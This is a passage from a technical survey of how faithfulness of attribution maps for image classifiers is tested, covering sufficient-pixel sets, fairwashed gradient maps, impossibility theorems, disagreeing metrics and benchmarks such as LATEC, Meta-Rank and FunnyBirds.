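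All of these are correct for the same network and the same picture. With a low limit, no pixel is needed, although the network uses all three. Wu, Wu and Barrett also got an empty explanation for a handwritten 0 when the limit was 1 per cent. They suggest colouring each pixel by the largest change it can tolerate, so the user sees several limits at once.

Even at 5 per cent, the average explanation contains 181 pixels, which is more than the number of inked pixels in a typical digit. A 5 per cent change in brightness is also hard to see, so we know only that the network tolerates faint changes to pixels outside the explanation. It may still depend on whether those pixels are black or white.

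Raising the limit brings in unrealistic pictures. Suppose b always equals a in the training data. In every real picture where b is 1, a is also 1 and the score is at least 3, so {b} is sufficient for real pictures. A verifier still rejects {b} because of (0, 1, 0), which never occurs. Removal tests also suffer from distribution shift, but the tester at least chooses the altered pictures. A verifier searches for the worst one, so a single odd pattern of noise is enough to keep a pixel in the explanation.

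Wu, Wu and Barrett suggest that smaller explanations may be more trustworthy, since the smaller ones in their experiments looked more sensible. Looking sensible makes an explanation plausible, but not necessarily faithful. A shorter explanation is easier to read, though the two minimal sets in the three-pixel example are equally true.

### Changing the map without changing the predictions

Two networks can also agree on every real picture and have completely different attribution maps. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with an imaginary bank. Its classifier approves a loan if

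score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

is positive, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient is (0.9, 0.1), which exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds taxes as a third input. Taxes are always 40 per cent of income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant. Adding 1,000 times this amount leaves every decision unchanged:

new score = 0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × taxes

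The gradient is now (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), and gender seems unimportant.

Anders and colleagues prove that something similar is possible whenever real data fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. Suppose pictures have D pixels but real ones vary in only d independent directions, and importance values are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Then for any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that has the same output on all real pictures and whose gradient map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. They used 30 directions to approximate the variation around an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, so the error would be at most 0.04.

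They tested this on MNIST by retraining a four-layer network. One term in the training loss kept the network's outputs close to the original ones, and another pulled its attribution maps towards a picture of the number 42. They did this for four kinds of map.

| Network | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.97% |
| Retrained to change gradient maps | 98.84% |
| Retrained to change gradient × input | 98.96% |
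| Retrained to change integrated gradients | 98.95% |
| Retrained to change LRP maps | 98.95% |

The retrained networks' maps closely resembled the 42, with a structural similarity of about 0.8 across the experiments. The mean squared difference between the original and retrained networks' class probabilities on MNIST was about 0.001. The predictions were therefore nearly the same, although the theorem would in principle allow them to be identical.

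The new gradient maps are still accurate for tiny changes to single pixels. If someone altered an applicant's taxes but not their income, the bank's new score would change enormously. But taxes and income always change together in real applicants, so the maps mislead people who read them as describing how the classifier treats those applicants.

An explanation can be provably correct and still hide the discrimination. For a man with income 1 and taxes 0.4, if each input can change by up to 0.05, the minimal sufficient set for the bank's new classifier is {income, taxes}. A change that small in either one can reverse the decision, whereas gender can vary within the limit without affecting it. If gender could switch between −1 and 1, the set would have to include it too.

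Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the map that points away from real data. In the bank example, this gives about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) for both classifiers, so gender is again the most important input. For an MNIST digit, they estimate the realistic directions from similar training digits. They found the corrected maps much harder to manipulate, even when they retrained the network specifically to change them.

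On CIFAR-10, the nearest pictures were too different from one another, so they trained another network to estimate the directions. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. CelebA faces would probably need such a network too, and the corrected map would depend on how well that network had learned what real faces look like.

### An impossibility theorem for attribution

Nobody has to manipulate a network for its attribution map to be uninformative. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who looks at the importance of one feature and wants to know how the network responds when that feature changes. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

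- **The method is complete.** Its importance values add up to the difference between the network's output for this input and its average output for a baseline.
- **The method is linear.** If the network just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would get if its own function were the whole network.
- **The baseline reaches outside the range of interest.** If the question is about changes of up to δ, some of the baseline values differ from the feature's current value by more than δ.
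- **The network could be one of many.** The possible networks include ones that behave in either of the ways the user wants to distinguish near the input, and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough for this.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any rule for answering the question from such a method's values satisfies

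specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the user wants to know whether the network responds to a feature. The sensitivity of a rule for deciding this is the probability that it detects a response when there is one, and its specificity is the probability that it finds none when there is none. Each is measured on the network where the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

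One pixel is enough to show why. Let its value be 0.8, let the baseline be black (0), and consider three networks.

| Network | Score for pixel value x up to 0.6 | Score above 0.6 | Importance at 0.8 | Effect of making the pixel slightly brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 0.8 | Score rises |
| B | 2x | 2.4 − 2x | 0.8 | Score falls |
| C | 4x/3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No change |

Each network's score is 0 for a black pixel and 0.8 for this one, so a complete method has to return 0.8 for all three. That number is the correct difference from black, but it doesn't show how the networks behave near 0.8.

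The theorem covers questions about what happens when a feature changes within a limited range. Someone who wants a different decision may ask whether raising a feature would increase the score. Another question is whether the network responds to a possible spurious feature, such as a watermark. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which are 1, −2 and 0 for the three networks and so distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects a response to sufficiently small changes. It can fail for larger ones. At 0.8, B's gradient suggests that darkening the pixel would raise the score, but making it black lowers the score to 0.

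Real networks may be better behaved than the worst case. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on MNIST, with an average accuracy of 99 per cent. They took 20 test digits, chose ten pixels at random, and recorded how the networks responded when each pixel changed by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP, integrated gradients, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all predicted these responses little better than chance, although the last three did much better on some tabular datasets.

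Part of the MNIST result may come from the blank background. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel an importance of exactly 0, so they cannot distinguish black pixels that affect the score from those that do not. Testing single pixels is also more demanding than most uses require, because people usually want to know about a stroke or a watermark.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends assigning importance to groups of features rather than to individual features. Such an explanation could give the two interchangeable strokes discussed earlier a joint importance of 10.

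### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing it by running the network. To find out whether a network responds to a feature within a distance δ, the tester tries n random values in that range and looks for a large enough change in the output. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and a response counts only if it reaches ε somewhere in the range, this test never reports a response that isn't there. It detects a real one with probability

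1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect a response with a probability of 92 per cent.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 per cent requires about 20,000 runs. At the same rate of growth, 20 pixels would need about 200 million runs. The calculation also requires knowing L, which may be large for an ordinary image classifier because nearly invisible changes can alter its prediction.

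A narrower question takes much less computation to answer. To check whether erasing a particular watermark changes the class, the tester runs the network only twice, with the watermark and without it. If the network is small enough for a verifier, a single query can cover every possible version of the watermark. The tester fixes the pixels outside the watermark and lets those inside take any value. If the verifier finds no violation, nothing drawn in that area can change the class of that picture. The proof does not extend to other pictures, because the watermark may decide the class in one where the digit is fainter.

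## Whether test results agree and carry over to other models and images

Researchers have checked whether faithfulness scores for attribution maps are repeatable, whether different scores agree with each other, and whether results from controlled tests carry over to other models and images. The scores often do badly on these checks, though testers can identify the causes of some of the disagreement.

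### Rankings that change from picture to picture

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed the method in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* from psychological testing, where statisticians measure how much several examiners agree. Each picture takes the place of an examiner. The tester ranks the explanation methods by their scores on each picture, then compares the rankings.

They used a convolutional network that correctly classified 86 per cent of CIFAR-10 test pictures. They compared four explanation methods, with an edge detector as a control: the size of the gradient, gradient × input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP). One kind of score was the average fall in the class probability as they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, either most relevant first (MoRF) or least relevant first (LeRF). The other was the correlation between a pixel's importance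 and the fall in probability after replacing that pixel alone.

Krippendorff's α summarises the agreement between rankings:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 if the ranking is the same for every picture and 0 if the rankings are random. Without ties, it is close to the average rank correlation between pairs of pictures. If five methods rank A, B, C, D, E on one picture and C, B, A, E, D on another, the correlation is 0.5. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

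| Score | Mean colour, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| One-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No value is close to 0.65, and the highest is partly due to the edge detector, which MoRF consistently ranked low. The averages over all 10,000 pictures were still very precise, so a tester can say with confidence which method has the higher average for this network, but can hardly predict which will score higher on the next picture.

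Tomsett and colleagues argue that a valid score must be reliable. This holds for repeated measurements of the same thing, but not necessarily for measurements on different pictures. Gradients may describe the network well on one picture and badly on another, and an accurate score would then rank the methods differently on the two. A low α could therefore mean that the score is unreliable or that the quality of the methods' explanations varies between pictures.

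A more direct check is to repeat the measurement on the same picture with a small change that should not matter. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced the same pixels with random colours instead of the mean colour, the two sets of MoRF scores correlated at 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the method. The best method also changed, from gradient × input to DeepSHAP. Much of the variation therefore comes from the test.

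### Pictures that lose their class easily

Scores also vary with how easily the network's confidence in a picture falls, whichever pixels the tester replaces. Frogs, for example, generally had better MoRF scores and worse LeRF scores than other classes. A large fall in probability improves the MoRF score but worsens the LeRF score, so both results would follow if the probability for frogs fell quickly regardless of which pixels were replaced.

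The correlations between the two scores fit this account. Across pictures, they ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. Tomsett and colleagues probably correlated the falls themselves. If so, a positive value means that a picture that scores well on one test tends to score badly on the other.

Suppose removing random pixels lowers the probability by an average of 0.6 for a frog and 0.2 for a ship. A map that scores 0.6 on the frog does no better than chance, while one that scores 0.4 on the ship does well, even though its raw score is lower. Subtracting the score of a random ranking on the same picture corrects for this, as does using the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves.

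### Random, edge and reversed maps

The result of a random ranking can be predicted, so it is a useful check on the score as well as on the maps. An edge detector is a less strict control because edges may matter to the network. In the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, the edge detector got the best LeRF score, ahead of every method that used the network.

They suggest this is because an edge detector gives little importance to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. The detector therefore scores well on the LeRF test even though it uses no information about the network. Replacing all the pixels along an edge with the mean colour also leaves the edge visible as a line of different contrast, so MoRF scores can be too low for maps that correctly highlight edges.

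In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues added a third control, a smooth blob always brightest in the centre of the picture. They applied 14 scores to nine explanation methods and the three controls, using 2,000 pictures each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They report that the controls exposed limitations in how the scores rank methods, and that the choice of baseline value had a large effect.

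A reversed map is a stricter control than any of these, and it needs no extra computation. Its MoRF result is the original map's LeRF result, and vice versa, so if there are no ties, the area between the curves keeps its size but changes sign. Negating every importance value has the same effect on the one-pixel correlation.

Gradient × input and DeepSHAP did worse than random under LeRF, as removing their lowest-ranked pixels lowered the probability more than removing random ones. If their rankings were reversed, MoRF would remove those same pixels first, so both maps would beat a random ranking, a result that Tomsett and colleagues did not report separately. Both maps also did well under MoRF with their original rankings, so beating a random ranking in that test cannot show that a map has its pixels in the right order.

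The pixels at the bottom of these two rankings have strongly negative values, which mark them as evidence against the class. Removing them should raise the class's probability, but the network already gave 59 per cent of the test pictures a probability above 0.99. The probability for those pictures could hardly rise, though it could fall a lot if removing the pixels also damaged the picture. Tomsett and colleagues found that both methods did better than random under LeRF when they looked only at the 1,600 pictures with a probability of 0.8 or less.

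### Making an explanation worse by known amounts

Controls fix the ends of the scale, and a tester can check the middle by starting with a correct explanation and spoiling it step by step. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, did this with artificial tabular data and a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability using a fixed curve. Each feature contributes its value times its weight to the sum, and these contributions form the correct explanation. They shuffled the explanations among a growing share of the examples, so that more and more examples had another example's explanation.

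The researchers expected a valid score to get steadily worse as they shuffled more rows. Of the three scores tested, only ablation, a version of the deletion test, did. PGI (prediction gap on important features), which adds random noise to the top k features and measures the change in the prediction, did not fall steadily. Bottleneck distance, which compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with the shapes of other sets, hardly changed until they had shuffled about half the rows.

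PGI fails partly because of the design. In a linear model, adding noise to a feature changes the score by the noise times the weight, regardless of the feature's value. Shuffling the explanations changes which example gets which list of top features but not the lists themselves, so the average change in the score across the dataset stays the same. The change in probability can vary only because the curve that converts scores to probabilities is steeper for some examples. PGI measures the response to small changes, while the correct explanation describes what each feature contributes compared with zero, so each could be accurate for its own intervention.

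Barr and colleagues also found that the settings of PGI could change which explanation ranked best. On emails labelled as spam or not, they computed integrated gradients with several reference inputs. One reference was best for k up to 11, another for k from 12 to 41, and a third for larger k. With one kind of noise, random explanations ranked above integrated gradients with one of the references. All these datasets are tabular, so the figures are not evidence about images, but the shuffling experiment would be easy to repeat on MNIST with a linear classifier.

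A complete check would also include slight disturbances that a good score should ignore, like those Hedström and colleagues used on their randomisation tests.

### Eleven scores for one property

The largest comparison of scores is LATEC, a benchmark that Klein, Lüth and colleagues introduced in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (NeurIPS 2024). It applies 20 scores, 11 of them meant to measure faithfulness, to 17 explanation methods, producing 326,790 maps and 378,000 score values. The data include photographs, satellite pictures, retinal scans, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as a set of points.

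The table shows how five methods rank among the 17 tested on images, with results combined over three datasets and three networks. Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference pictures.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| Expected gradients | 4 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Grad-CAM | 12 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
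| Guided backpropagation | 8 | 10 | 17 | 3 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 | 16 |

Guided backpropagation ranks third or last on some scores but first on two others, which correlate importance with the fall in probability. A developer could find a respectable score to justify recommending almost any of these methods.

For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether its 11 positions were significantly closer together than random positions would be. On average, this was true in 44 per cent of the combinations of dataset and network. The figure ranged from 0 per cent for occlusion, which covers one patch of the picture at a time, to 100 per cent for expected gradients. Among the 14 methods tested on ResNet-50, a method's position varied between scores with a standard deviation of about 3.4 places, compared with about 4.0 for random positions.

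Some of the disagreement is systematic. Six of the 17 methods produce coarse maps. Three are related to Grad-CAM, and three use the attention values inside transformers. These six methods take the top six positions on ROAD, but their positions on deletion vary widely. This fits the finding by Song and colleagues that blurring a map nearly always improves its ROAD score. The coarse maps may also be more faithful, but their high ROAD rankings may partly reflect their smoothness.

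Klein and colleagues recommend using many scores and reporting both the average position and the spread. Expected gradients did well on images, with an average position of 5.9 for faithfulness. Using many scores protects against a developer who picks one convenient score. It helps less when several scores share a fault, and most of the 11 scores remove or replace parts of the input. Each score counts equally in the average, so adding three more versions of deletion would change the result without adding much evidence. LATEC only compares methods with each other, so the top-ranked method could still be unfaithful.

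### Scores that agree for the wrong reason

LATEC's three complexity scores agreed almost perfectly about which maps were simple and which were complicated. Klein and colleagues still distrust them, because they ranked several coarse maps among the most complicated, although people would probably find those maps easier to read than scattered dots. All three scores treat each pixel separately, so they rate a solid block of 100 pixels the same as 100 scattered pixels. Klein and colleagues point out that the scores' inventors introduced them on small images, such as those of MNIST and CIFAR-10, where this may matter less.

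Stassin and colleagues found similar overlap. Two complexity scores ranked the methods almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 1.00. The average and maximum versions of a stability score also ranked them almost identically, so reporting both scores in either pair adds almost no information.

Agreement can mislead when it is the criterion for choosing explanations. Barr and colleagues used bottleneck distance to favour the set of explanations with the smallest average distance to all the others. They acknowledge that if most of the candidates are poor in the same way, this procedure will choose one of the poor ones.

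### Whether a better score helps people predict the classifier

Someone who understands what a classifier relies on should be able to predict its answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 participants recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures together with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new pictures without maps, which prevented them from reading the answer off an explanation that encoded the class.

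Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first separated huskies from wolves and had learned to use the background. The second separated two families of plants by their leaves, which most people cannot do. The third separated kit foxes from red foxes and was often wrong. In the two animal tasks, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so recognising the animal did not help people predict them.

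The table gives each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a group that saw no maps, combined over the three rounds. The control map highlights eye-catching parts of the picture without using the classifier.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
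| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the wolves. Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaves, and nothing helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues then compared these results with each method's deletion score. Methods with better deletion scores did not tend to be more useful, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. Some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. This evidence is weak because there were only six methods per task, and a correlation across six methods must exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant.

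The result could also mean either that the deletion score measures faithfulness badly, or that it measures faithfulness well but people cannot use what the faithful maps contain. Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and human judgement allows for the second reading, and Colin and colleagues lean towards it for the foxes. They found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. A map that highlights the ears of both foxes shows which region the network uses, but not which ear shape it associates with which fox. Under either reading, someone choosing a method for human users can't rely on its deletion score.

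### The same test on another network

Published comparisons usually cover one or two networks, and readers tend to assume that the method that scores best there will also score best on their own network. Duan, Li and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, using a benchmark called Meta-Rank. They compared eight attribution methods on various combinations of six convolutional networks and four photo datasets, under both removal orders. They counted a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong.

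- Between two networks trained on the same photographs, the correlation was strong in 2 of 18 comparisons.
- Between two collections of photographs with the same type of network, it was strong in 5 of 18.
- Between MoRF and LeRF on the same network and photographs, it was strong in none of nine.

They also replaced simple removal with ROAD's noisy interpolation in four cases. None of the correlations between these cases was strong, although Rong and colleagues had found that interpolation made the two removal orders agree better on CIFAR-10.

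The threshold is high. If one of eight methods drops from first to fifth place and the others keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. Several of the methods are also closely related and may have nearly tied scores, so a small change can reorder them. Two rankings can therefore be broadly similar even when their correlation is "not strong".

But random error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 at four points during its training on satellite images and ranked the methods each time. The rankings after 100, 150 and 200 rounds of training were almost the same. If the test were mostly noise, these rankings would have varied too. The ranking seems to be stable for a single network but to change with the type of network or the data.

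Klein and colleagues concluded more optimistically from LATEC that rankings usually carry over between datasets and networks if the data are of a similar kind, though they name methods related to Grad-CAM and LRP as exceptions. Part of the disagreement with Meta-Rank probably comes from averaging. Meta-Rank compares individual cases, while LATEC combines results over several settings before ranking, which hides many reversals in the rankings. The average is useful for finding which method usually does well, but the individual cases better show how wrong that average may be for a particular network.

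Duan and colleagues combine comparisons between pairs of methods into one score per method. For each pair, they calculate P, the share of cases in which one method beats the other, convert it to log(P / (1 − P)), and fit the scores to these values. Gradient × input scores highest at 2.32, followed by integrated gradients at 2.07. If the logarithms are natural, this gap of 0.25 corresponds to winning 56 per cent of the time, so the order of the top two would be a poor basis for choosing between them. Plain gradients score −0.05, and on the same assumption gradient × input's lead over them corresponds to winning 91 per cent of the time.

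### From small inputs to large ones

In LATEC, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked much lower for faithfulness on images than on point clouds, which have fewer inputs. Their average ranks were 14.7 and 14.3 among 17 methods on images, but 5.2 and 7.0 among 14 on point clouds. An earlier study had found KernelSHAP highly faithful on smaller images. On large images, both methods must group pixels into regions before switching them on and off, and the result depends on how well those regions suit the image.

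In *SVEA*, Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and Plataniotis propose a quick first test on small data, in three steps. They use MNIST-1D, in which each example is a signal of 40 numbers instead of a picture. Each digit has its own pattern of 12 points, and the program that generates the data pads, shifts and distorts the pattern and adds noise. Their convolutional network has 13,960 weights and is 87.7 per cent accurate.

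1. Compute an attribution map for every signal and find its highest point.
2. Cut out a window of 12 numbers around that point.
3. Train a linear classifier on the windows alone and measure its accuracy.

A linear classifier can't reliably recognise a pattern whose position varies, so it is right only 29.7 per cent of the time on whole signals. If the map highlights the pattern, the pattern appears in roughly the same place in each window and accuracy rises. RISE, which averages the network's responses to thousands of randomly masked copies, gave the highest accuracy at 66.4 per cent, followed by integrated gradients at 65.1. Grad-CAM reached 47.6 and plain gradients 32.7. Training on the windows takes about 18 seconds on an ordinary processor.

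Sattarzadeh and colleagues report that their ranking correlates highly with two earlier scores, which hide everything outside the window and measure how often, or by how much, the network's confidence changes. The rank correlations work out at 0.93 and 0.79 for the eight methods. But all three scores use the same signals, network and windows, so their agreement is no evidence that the ranking holds for photographs. They themselves expect changes at larger scale, writing that RISE spreads importance over the whole picture when there are many inputs and that integrated gradients do worse in large applications.

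The test has another weakness, even on small data. The linear classifier learns the true labels from the windows, so a program that found the pattern without using the network would score very well. SVEA does not include such a program as a control.

Tomsett and colleagues also found small problems of limited use. They first generated pictures by simple rules and used very simple models, for which they could work out the correct maps, but the results did not show what happened with more complex networks and data.

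### Artificial birds with removable parts

A controlled testbed need not be tiny. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth generated 50,500 pictures of cartoon-like birds from 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary. A person who knew the species classified 97.4 per cent of the test pictures correctly.

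The tester can delete a beak and render the bird again, which leaves no grey or black patch in the image. The training data also include birds with missing parts, labelled with every species they could belong to, so a bird without a beak is not new to the network. This satisfies the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues. The tester treats the fall in the species' score after deleting a part as that part's true importance. To test an attribution map, the tester adds up the importance it assigns inside each part, ranks the parts by these totals, and compares that ranking with the one based on the falls in score.

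This comparison deletes one part at a time, and deleting any single part may change little if the network can identify the bird from the others, as with the interchangeable strokes. That can often happen, since wings and tails alone have 54 possible combinations for 50 species, so two or three parts are often enough. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately, and they add tests that keep or delete several parts together.

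FunnyBirds tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. All of them were weak at ranking the bird's parts by importance, even those that found the right parts. Every method that can be applied to any network scored better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50. The order of the methods also changed between networks, which agrees with Meta-Rank, but FunnyBirds shows this without the distortion that removing pixels causes.

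Some of Hesse and colleagues' additional analyses measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. One counterfactual method explains a decision by swapping regions between two pictures, and they count a swap as wrong if it exchanges mismatched parts, such as an eye for a neck. A person would find such a swap odd, but the network may respond to it.

Hesse and colleagues also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, which hardly affected their results because the networks learned to ignore them. This is mildly reassuring about the cartoon style, but it does not show that the results hold for photographs, where the background often helps to predict the class, so training does not teach a network to ignore it.

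### What MNIST and CelebA make easy

The properties that make a testbed convenient also determine which faults it can expose.

| Property | What it makes easier | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: one centred object | Comparing the same pixel across pictures | A map that favours the centre or the object regardless of the network |
| MNIST: empty background | Erasing a stroke | A method that wrongly highlights irrelevant objects or ignores gaps |
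| MNIST: small networks | Proofs, repeated training, weights set by hand | Noise, coarse maps and high cost in large networks |
| CelebA: aligned faces | Editing, and comparing features across faces | A method that cannot follow a feature that moves |
| CelebA: correlated attributes | Finding classifiers with real shortcuts | An explanation that names the wrong one of two attributes |
| CelebA: good generators | Realistic counterfactuals | A method that depends on the generator's quality |

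Because MNIST digits are centred, removing pixels in the order given by a fixed map that ranks the central 400 first will remove nearly all the ink once 51 per cent of the picture is gone, whereas removing the same number at random will remove about half. Stassin and colleagues' blob is the natural control for this. Randomisation tests are also weaker on MNIST because each image contains a single object, the digit, and both a trained and an untrained network may respond to it.

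MNIST's empty background makes black a convenient baseline, except for gaps between strokes, which are already black. But it also leaves an explanation method with no irrelevant content to ignore. BlockMNIST's null block and the background objects in FunnyBirds add such content. CelebA photographs contain hair, clothing and scenery, which a method has to deal with whether or not the network uses them.

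Small networks allow experiments that would take too much computation on large ones, such as training 200 copies or proving that a set of pixels is sufficient. But tests on small networks can miss faults that appear with larger networks or images. Grad-CAM's map has the resolution of a late layer, so its quality depends on how much detail the network has discarded by then. RISE must cover 40 positions in MNIST-1D but 50,176 in an ordinary ImageNet picture.

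Alignment puts the mouth in roughly the same place in most CelebA pictures. A map that always highlighted the lower middle of the picture would therefore look sensible for every smile classifier, including one that relied on the background. Moving or flipping the face within the frame would easily expose such a map, provided the tester checks that the classifier still gives the same answer.

The correlations between attributes give classifiers real shortcuts to learn, but they also make it possible to mistake an explanation based on lipstick for one based on gender. Label errors make the two harder to tell apart.

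Faces are also unusually easy to edit. Generators reproduce them well, and CelebA's labels supply the directions that DiDAE edits along. Few other datasets have similar labels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of very different objects, so a generator has to cover far more variation, and its labels name the object without describing its parts or colours. Cohen and colleagues had the same difficulty on a smaller scale when editing birds. A high flip rate and realistic edits on CelebA are therefore partly due to the generator, and the explainer may achieve neither on other images.

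### What a failure on a small testbed is worth

A good result on MNIST is weak evidence of how an explanation method will perform on a large photograph classifier, because many faults appear only with larger inputs, other networks or a real background. A bad result can be much more informative, because a method that fails where the tester knows the answer has a defect that its developers need to explain.

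A method may get a bad score without being at fault. The tester may have assumed a rule that the network did not learn, as with the smile classifier that follows the backdrop, or used a score that measures something else, as with PGI in the shuffling experiment. A fault in the method may also depend on an unnatural feature of the testbed, such as the abrupt colour detector in AttributionLab. On a small testbed, the tester can tell these possibilities apart within minutes by printing the weights, adding a reversed map, changing one feature and running everything again. On a large photograph classifier, the same bad score would not rule out any of them.

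Small testbeds are also the best place to find faults in the scores. For example, the selector that conveyed a digit through one pixel revealed a weakness in tests that researchers were already using on larger data. If a score rates an uninformative map of a handwritten 7 highly, researchers need a reason to believe it would not do the same for a face.

Choosing between the remaining methods requires a test on the intended network and images. Hesse and colleagues recommend using both a controlled dataset, for a well-founded assessment, and natural images, for realism. If the two results disagree, the controlled one shows what the method can do when the correct explanation is known, while the one from natural images may reflect either the method or the score used to evaluate it.
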